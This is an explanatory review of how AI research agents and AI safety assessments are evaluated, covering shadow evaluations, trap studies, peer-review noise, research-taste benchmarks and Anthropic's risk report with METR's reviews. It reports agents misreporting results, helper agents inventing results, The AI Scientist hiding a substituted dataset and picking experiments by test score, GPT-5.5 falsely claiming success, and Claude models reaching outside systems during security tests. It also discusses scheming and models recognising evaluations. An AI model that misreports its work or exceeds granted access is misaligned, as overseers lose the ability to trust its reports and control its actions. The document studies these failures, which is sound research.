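The agent, running Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and had to work out what each one did. It proposed three to five hypotheses at a time, ran experiments and revised the hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones. The agent's results were fairly close to the experts', but no better overall than those from a single request to Claude that included a fixed set of experimental results.

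The comparison had several flaws, including that some of the published answers were doubtful. Experts had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a check on 150 passages, it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent would have lost marks for reporting this accurately.

Claude could also recall at least one of the answers without any data. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit, it listed specific heads and what they do. During the experiment, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of being familiar with the circuit. For another task, Claude could guess something close to the published answer without having memorised it.

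Haklay and colleagues tested how much the experiments mattered by mixing the results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success. Accuracy may have held steady at lower noise levels either because Claude relied partly on memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

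They also devised a test that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their parameters should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. The table gives the average score for each grouping. The best possible score is 1, and a negative score means that heads tend to resemble those in other groups more than those in their own.

| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | Single request |
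|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated methods did better than random grouping but usually worse than the experts. The difference was clearest on the object-tracking circuit, which has 64 heads. The test gives objective feedback, and an agent can't pass it by recalling the wording of a paper. But it checks only the groups, so an agent could group the right heads together and still describe their function wrongly.

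*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes checking an agent's whole research process by running its code as well as reading its report. The evaluators answer yes-or-no questions about whether the work is coherent, reproducible and general. In one example, an agent wrote in its documentation that the circuit it had found "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although its own verification had measured the circuit's performance at −4.2%. Rerunning the code can expose a contradiction like this, but it can't show that an explanation passed the agent's tests because they were too easy.

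## Open-ended research questions: agents' papers graded by experts

Researchers can compare an agent's account of a known circuit with a published one, but a new research question has no published answer. Experts usually judge the finished paper instead, so it matters who reads it and what they can check.

### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. These reviewers were unusually well qualified because they had spent months on the question. The agent could not look up their answer or remember it from training.

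Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was about whether a model's personality traits, such as formality or caution, correspond to directions in its parameters, which would let developers measure, combine and adjust them. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly, and that uses something specific to this type of model.

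Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, GPU time and web access. It could start helper agents, including one that reviewed drafts from the PDF alone, and it could use three outside AI reviewing tools. The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
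| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU machines and wrote scripts to reproduce their results. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. The literature searches impressed the reviewers, who found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

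From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five causes of failure:

- The agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable result needs.
- They found no creative way around weaknesses in their research design.
- They did not abandon failing approaches and start again.
- They managed time and money badly.
- They lost track of their instructions.

### Failed tests reported as findings

Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial data, dropped it when the test failed and moved on to a less interesting one. The alarm agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and tried no others, though it had more than 100 hours left. It concluded that no alarm could gain anything from the model's internal workings, and made this a main result of its paper.

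Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to this general claim "a huge leap". In his experience, the signals the agent tried do fail, so its individual results may well be right. But they don't support a conclusion about signals it never tried, and small tests are weak evidence even about the ones it did.

Suppose that each of six ideas has a 20% chance of working. A small test detects a working idea 30% of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an idea works after it has failed the test is

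0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.16.

Before any tests, the chance that at least one of the six ideas works is 74%. After six failures it is still 64%. If the tests detected working ideas 90% of the time, six failures would reduce it to 14%.

The traits paper had similar weaknesses. The agent chose five traits by hand. For a trait such as cheerfulness, it trained the model on cheerful text, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of cheerful vocabulary. The reviewer, David Africa, objected that this measure could be circular, since the training itself would raise the count.

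Africa did find one result interesting. Training a model on harmful answers in a narrow area can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent's model adopted the style of such a misaligned model without its harmful behaviour. However, the agent's training sets were small, and Africa noted that the wider misbehaviour is hard to produce even under normal conditions. The lack of harmful behaviour could therefore be another negative result from a weak test.

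Mistaken negatives like these are a likely source of drift, because people have little reason to retest an approach that a paper has ruled out. The same is true of good training recipes that look bad on small models. If a paper instead makes a method look promising, other people will try to use it and may discover that it fails.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make its paper more convincing. Both agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The agents on Anthropic's and Arcadia's leaderboards had behaved worse, but they were trying to maximise a score.

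### Criticism answered with caveats

The helper that reviewed drafts never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. It questioned whether a fixed word list could measure verbosity rather than topic, and noted that the failure of six statistics did not show that the model's internal workings offered no advantage.

The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications, which made the papers more accurate but the studies no more informative. "None of our six signals worked on these datasets" may be true, but a reader learns very little from it about whether a better alarm is possible. The caveats also made the papers harder to read, and Africa complained that the hedging often obscured what the agent had done and found.

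Sometimes the agents did respond with experiments. After a first review score of 3 out of 10, the traits agent ran stronger tests that the reviewer had demanded. It later compared its method with a rival method on an equal training budget, and the result overturned its main claim. On the final day it spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. But neither agent redesigned its study from scratch, although each could have given the question to a helper that didn't know about the failed attempts.

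Part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed fatal flaws next to minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents also relied too much on the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the stricter reviews may not have been reliable measures of quality either. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

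The agents also had time and credits to do more. The traits agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their credits unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected it again. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

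### The repeat and its limits

To find out whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents. This agent had the opposite problem with money. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Like the first agent, it produced an underpowered negative result and nothing new. It improved on the first agent in one way, by building its work around a dataset with a real change in the data. That matters because the first agent's alarm had scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones (guessing would score 0.5).

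Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the AI reviewer, which had no competing paper, made several of the same criticisms.

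The study also had no human team work on the same questions for six days, so the scores can't show how much worse the agents did than people would have. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had made no progress, whereas a human researcher could have reported the failure privately and moved on.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes similar failures in a different automated system. The system's hypotheses were too simple to support a conclusion, and it ran experiments with a single random seed, which doesn't show how much the results vary by chance. It also misread a paper's future-work section as support for an approach that the paper's authors had never intended.

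### Faults that the finished paper hides

Africa and Nguyen could find the main problems by reading the papers, because the agents described their methods honestly and the reviewers knew the subject. Other faults are hard to see in a paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four such faults in Agent Laboratory and Sakana's The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a study and write it up.

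Luo and colleagues invented a task that neither system could have learned in training. The systems had to develop a program that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "the number of squares is even". The researchers then built a separate test to detect each fault.

| Suspected fault | Trap | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 20 datasets with random names, in random order, with the best previous score on each | The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest group, against 18% when it saw no scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of cases. |
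| Training on test data | Wrong labels on 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that honest scores should not go much above 80% or 70% | Neither trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced or cut down the dataset. |
| Reporting only the flattering metric | Two equally valid metrics, with wrong labels placed so that one came out lower | Neither favoured the higher metric. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one the instructions listed first. |
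| Choosing results by test score | Five finished experiments, shown once with their real test scores and once with the order of those scores reversed | Both systems often switched to experiments with better test scores. |

With the second trap, Luo and colleagues found a problem they had not been looking for. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported between 97% and 100% accuracy where the ceiling was 70% or 80%. It had not used the supplied dataset as instructed, and its papers sometimes did not mention this. A reader of a paper that left this out would see an excellent score on what looked like the standard test.

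The fourth trap produced the clearest evidence of bias. Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores but left each experiment's training and validation scores unchanged, so a system that didn't use the test scores would have made the same choices in both conditions. With the real scores, The AI Scientist chose the experiment that was best in training and validation 82% of the time and never chose the worst. With the test scores reversed, it chose the best 31.5% of the time and the worst 49%. Agent Laboratory chose the best 78.5% of the time with the real scores and 43.5% with the reversed ones.

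Both systems used models that are now old, and newer models may follow instructions about data more faithfully. But a better model would not necessarily remove the bias towards high test scores, because the designers gave the selection step access to those scores, so the test data were no longer held out.

Luo and colleagues next tested whether an AI auditor could detect the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, which is close to chance, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code. The gain was largest for training on test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites overall figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from a later version of the study.

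An accuracy of 74% is less useful in practice than it sounds, because the auditor found 78.3% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the projects without them. If one project in ten had a particular fault, only about 22% of the auditor's alarms for that fault would be correct. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults by editing code and logs, and natural faults may be harder or easier to find. The comparison still shows that the paper alone gave this auditor almost no useful information, and conference reviewers usually judge little beyond the paper.

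### Why acceptance by a conference is weak evidence

The best-known success of automated research is a paper that passed peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough on average for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

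The AI had written the whole paper without human edits, which was an advance at the time. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team had picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. Even if each of the three papers had only a 30% chance of acceptance, there was a 66% chance that at least one would get in. The team itself judged that one paper was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference.

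Reviewers also often disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. The two figures are consistent because most submissions are rejected. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 24, then each accepts 12 that the other rejects, and both accept only 13. Two committees that chose at random would both accept about six.

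More reviewers would reduce this noise, but they would still miss faults that aren't visible in the paper. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the main arguments and does not expect them to verify every line. Liu and colleagues cite an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist that found incorrect or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts. A reviewer without the raw results may be unable to notice such errors.

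AI reviewers are cheaper but can be too lenient. Yamada and colleagues built one and tested it on papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. Yamada and colleagues used this reviewer to show that The AI Scientist's papers improved with newer models. The trend may be real, but the evidence for it comes partly from a reviewer that accepts many weak papers.

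Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations recognised serious objections without acting on them.

### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask what happens if this continues. Authors choose between safe work, designed to get accepted, and exploratory work. Reviewers choose between careful checking and quick judgements based on surface features. In the main example, an acceptance is worth 1 to the author, safe work costs 0.1 and exploratory work costs 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of safe papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and quick reviewers do the reverse. If a share y of reviews is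 quick, the average payoffs are

safe: 0.35 + 0.2y, exploratory: 0.45 − 0.2y.

Authors therefore gain more from safe work than from exploratory work once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. Safe work also increases the reviewers' workload, and once more than half of authors choose it, reviewers gain more from reviewing quickly. Because each group's choice reinforces the other's, the field ends up either with exploratory work and careful reviews or with safe work and quick reviews, depending on where it starts and how fast each group adapts.

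The acceptance rate is 65% in both outcomes, so it doesn't show the decline in scientific value. If an accepted exploratory paper has a value of 1 and an accepted safe paper has a value of 0.6, the average value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39.

Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The loss also depends on the assumed value of safe work. If a safe paper were worth 1.2 times as much as an exploratory one, the same change in behaviour would raise the total to 0.78. The model shows how a conference could get worse without any change in its acceptance rate, but it is not evidence that this is happening at any conference.

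### Newer models on a research group's own work

Models released since the summer have done better at some research work. Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it sets for them. Its October round gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. But it had already dropped one simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

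One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes resembles those in the shadow evaluations. In a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A rerun with a higher limit would have exposed the mistake with little effort, but the agent would first have had to consider that its own set-up might be at fault.

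*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, well above its predecessor's 65% if the two rounds are comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although it roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the benchmarks did not reflect a large difference in how well the two models did this work.

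On the research tasks, the models showed weaknesses much like those Kirgis and colleagues had found in older models. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Self-review is therefore a poor remedy, because an agent may keep its own draft over a better one. If agents also judge research proposals, the same bias could affect the choice of what to study.

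## Research judgement and overall safety assessments

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can judge which AI safety experiments are worth running. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of research proposals, and for each pair a model has to pick the one that experienced safety researchers prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time.

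### Where the labels come from

The team started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which questions might have led to them, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of those questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set, first alone and then in pairs, and could revise their scores after discussion.

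At first, researchers agreed on which proposal they preferred only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not help, but agreement reached 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after a discussion. The team then kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. The 77% applies to these pairs, so it measures how often experts agree on the clearest cases.

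Baig and colleagues also sorted the researchers' disagreements by cause. In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed on an empirical question that an experiment could answer, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, which no experiment can settle. In another 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

The labels are ten researchers' opinions of proposals that nobody has carried out. A model that matched them perfectly could comment on drafts as a colleague would, but it would make the same mistakes as the researchers. A model with better judgement would lose marks wherever the researchers were wrong. Most physicists in 1880 believed in the aether, for example, so a similar benchmark based on their preferences would have rewarded proposals to study it.

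Fable 5's 60% is also weak evidence of skill. On 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of 5.2 points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the top score would be 59.6% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some ability, but the other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance. Progress on other benchmarks has evidently not carried over to this one.

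Some of the models' mistakes have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it, despite instructions not to focus on this. In the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but that is only about three more correct answers.

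### Judgement that an experiment can correct

Models do much better when they can test their ideas as they go. In *TasteVal* (2026), P-Zero Research gave models eight scored research problems. The model designed one experiment after another, while a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, and the model's run cost about a thirtieth of the average for an expert's run. With eight tasks, the factor of 2.3 is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37), but the contrast with TASTE is large. A poor choice of experiment in *TasteVal* soon produces a poor result, so the model can try a different approach.

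*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested the step before that, proposing research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on research published up to 2025, which the study compared with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models took up many of the same tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals only slightly below the human papers for presentation but much further below them for expected success. Proposals that no human paper resembled did worst, which suggests that they were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. The reviewers did not see the proposals carried out, so these ratings are predictions.

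### From proxies to a verdict on safety

A poor safety assessment could do more harm than the time wasted on a poorly chosen project, because it could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people align the next. This work produces an overall safety assessment, which they define as an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. An error in one assessment can therefore affect all the later ones.

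Their argument that this plan could fail even if no agent intends harm has five steps:

1. Nobody can directly observe whether a highly capable model would misbehave when it mattered. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models with planted flaws and probes of a model's activations, and somebody has to judge what each result implies.
2. People make systematic errors in such judgements, and agents trained on people's approval learn to make them too.
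3. Errors in agents' work are harder to find. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that no person would make, produce more than reviewers can read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.
4. The studies share assumptions, and the agents share parameters and training data, so the studies tend to be wrong together. An assessment that treats them as independent will be too confident, even if each study describes its own uncertainty correctly.
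5. In most fields, later work exposes many of these errors. In alignment, an error may come to light only after the company has deployed the model.

Training in the third step can mislead reviewers even when it improves the work. Suppose an agent's reports contain 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. The reviewers find 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes all the obvious errors, they find 2 and miss 18. The reports have improved, but reviewers who used to find 74 errors and now find 2 could easily conclude that almost none are left.

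The evidence for the third step is mostly indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite known failures, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting success 29% of the time in a test with impossible coding tasks. People caught those failures, so those examples can't show how many others go unnoticed. Measuring that directly would require agents to research questions that somebody else can answer reliably, and such questions are rare in this part of alignment research.

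Agents may also come to choose the proxies. People built the benchmarks for the ten failures that Chen and colleagues' agents reduced. If agents design the next benchmarks, Bowkis and colleagues expect the flaws to be harder to spot. Every study that optimises a flawed benchmark will inherit its flaw.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

A numerical example shows how much the fourth step can matter. Suppose that ten studies examine a model. Each reports "safe" with a probability of 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is not, and all ten report "safe". If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds that the model is safe. A reader who starts with even odds ends up with

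(0.8 / 0.4)¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, and that this assumption has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, each study reports "safe" with a probability of 0.8 whether or not the model is safe. A safe model still gets ten "safe" reports with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. For an unsafe model, the probability is

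0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.0216.

The odds that the model is safe are therefore 0.107 / 0.0216, or about 5 to 1. The chance that it is unsafe is 17%, compared with 0.1% if the studies are independent.

| Studies, all reporting "safe" | Odds if independent | Odds with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 4.98 to 1 |
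| 100 | about 10³⁰ to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Further studies cannot raise the odds above 5 to 1, because an unsafe model would pass all of them if the assumption were false. Testing the assumption is much more useful. If tests reduced the chance that it is false from 20% to 5%, the same ten studies would give odds of about 20 to 1. Dividing the studies into two groups of five that rest on independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being false, would also give odds of about 20 to 1.

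This calculation is easy only because the example specifies the assumption and its probability. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how models acquire their character, a connection that an assessor might not notice. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that treated this as impossible becomes unreliable at once. Banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when they priced mortgage securities using correlations from years of rising house prices.

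An assessor could keep the connections manageable by relying on a few key papers, but someone would have to choose them. If an agent chooses them, the assessment depends on its judgement of which research matters, and models did poorly at this in TASTE.

People may also respond to unreliable research by trusting all of it less. If a reader thinks the shared assumption has a 50% chance of being false, the ten studies yield odds of only 2 to 1. That reader is unlikely to be overconfident, but has learned very little from them. Weak feedback can therefore make automated research less useful even when it doesn't lead people to a false conclusion.

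### How much of the work experiments can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he thinks the easily tested part of alignment research can help with the rest. Besides judging an agent's output, people can study the process that produced it. They could observe how agents behave on tasks whose answers people can check, then investigate whether good performance carries over to tasks without such answers. Agents could run a great many of these experiments and also test methods that help people evaluate difficult work.

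He expects such help to have limits. For example, he thinks it would be hard to enable average crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory. He also notes that evaluation problems would slow the automation of other research, so companies have a strong reason to solve them, but the solutions might come too late for alignment.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that researchers can establish whether good performance carries over to tasks that nobody can mark, because performance on those tasks can't be measured. They suggest two partial substitutes. One tests whether a checking method leads non-experts to the right answer on problems that only experts can mark. The other uses research finished after the agent's training data ends. Either could expose a bad checking method, but success would be weaker evidence that a method works, because it might still fail on problems beyond any human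 expert.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating alignment research as a single activity. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates it into three:

- Empirical research designs and runs experiments, given some idea of what to aim for.
- Conceptual research works out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it.
- Direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

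He classes benchmark design as conceptual work, although the people who run experiments usually design the benchmarks too and often find that the hardest part. By this division, running an honesty test is empirical research, which agents can already do fairly well, while deciding whether the test measures honesty is conceptual. Carlsmith's optimism applies better to running the test, and the worries of Bowkis and colleagues apply better to deciding what it measures.

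Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to become automated without special effort, because it needs much the same skills as making models more capable. He therefore gives more priority to deciding what agents should measure and improve. Otherwise, agents could run thousands of sound experiments to raise scores that have little to do with safety, and the research would drift even if every result were true.

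### The test that nobody can safely run

The most direct test of alignment research would be to deploy a highly capable system and see whether it does serious harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this gives capability research an advantage. A company that wants an AI to make money can let it trade first with imaginary money and then with real money, and finally let it try to raise the value of a whole company. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but the company could learn from several failures even at the last stage. In capability research, benchmark scores eventually help answer even vague questions, such as whether a research idea is good.

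Researchers can safely test alignment only indirectly, because a direct test could be catastrophic. If agents get good feedback on capability research but not on alignment research, capabilities may advance faster than people can make them safe. This could happen even if slower work would have solved the alignment problem.

The strength of this argument depends on how abruptly models change. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, deploying it tests the existing methods at slightly higher risk, and researchers can learn from failures that do limited harm. A sudden jump would remove these intermediate tests. The note treats the abruptness of change as an open disagreement, along with how much researchers can learn from today's experiments about systems that surpass people. Bowkis and colleagues point out that misaligned behaviour in current models is often easy to catch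 because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning. Methods that rely on this may stop working before anyone sees them fail.

### Anthropic's risk report and its reviewers

Companies already make overall safety assessments, though mostly of models they consider too limited to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to July. The report raised the company's rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

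The rating rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that the company has considered the relevant threats. Another is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, the training of the models in question, and tests of those models. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

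Concluding "very unlikely" from these judgements is reasonable if the arguments are largely independent. But Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If they do, both the tests of current models and some of the company's experience with earlier ones could be misleading. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, but a Claude model's opinion is hardly independent evidence about Claude models.

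METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

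The review is useful because it shows which part of Anthropic's argument outsiders found convincing, but it adds little independent evidence about the models. METR based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so an error in Anthropic's data could have misled them both. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

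METR was not confident either that its methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement is even weaker evidence that the risk is low. For example, if reviewers would agree with a "low" rating 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is higher, their agreement multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 1.5.

Earlier reviews followed a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak and relied partly on weeks of deployment without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but considered Anthropic's evidence too weak to show this. It relied partly on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In both cases,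 deployment provided feedback that the company's report could not, and a mistake at that level of capability was probably survivable.

Deployment gives less warning of failures that nobody notices. The August report disclosed that a safety classifier had left a gap for eleven months before Anthropic discovered it. The discovery led the company to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks. Claude models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an agent searched about 141,000 transcripts and the company identified three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from seven months earlier.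 Anthropic found these transcripts only while collecting material for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Automatic filters selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, although it would still miss any kind of incident that the filters or Claude tend to overlook.

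METR had much more access for its November reviews, which covered the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. More access did not remove the uncertainty, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check how METR weighed it.

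The argument from limited capabilities also gets weaker with each new model. Researchers can measure many capabilities fairly well, but Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a low risk rating has to depend on its alignment and the company's safeguards. METR had less confidence in those parts of the August assessment.

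## Safeguards from other sciences and which of them carried over

Human genetics once had at least as many false findings as psychology, and it has largely got rid of them. Until the mid-2000s, geneticists who wanted to explain a disease usually picked a candidate gene, one whose known function made it a plausible cause, and compared a few hundred patients with healthy people. *Genetics in psychiatry* cites a 2002 review in which only six of 166 associations tested by several teams had replicated consistently.

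The best-known candidate gene for depression was SLC6A4, which helps transport serotonin. According to CU Boulder's *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?* (2019), some 20 years of research suggested that people with a short version of the gene were at greater risk of depression, particularly after early trauma. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes on samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people and found no clear evidence that any of them affected depression, alone or together with childhood trauma. As a group, the 18 were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes, so most of the associations reported in hundreds of earlier papers were probably false.

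### A threshold for a million tests

Geneticists solved the problem by no longer choosing genes in advance. In a genome-wide association study, they test common variants across the whole genome and look for those that occur more often in patients. This involves so many tests that the usual 5% threshold is useless. With a million tests and no real effects, about 50,000 variants would pass it. Geneticists therefore divide the threshold by the number of tests, as *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* explains:

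0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

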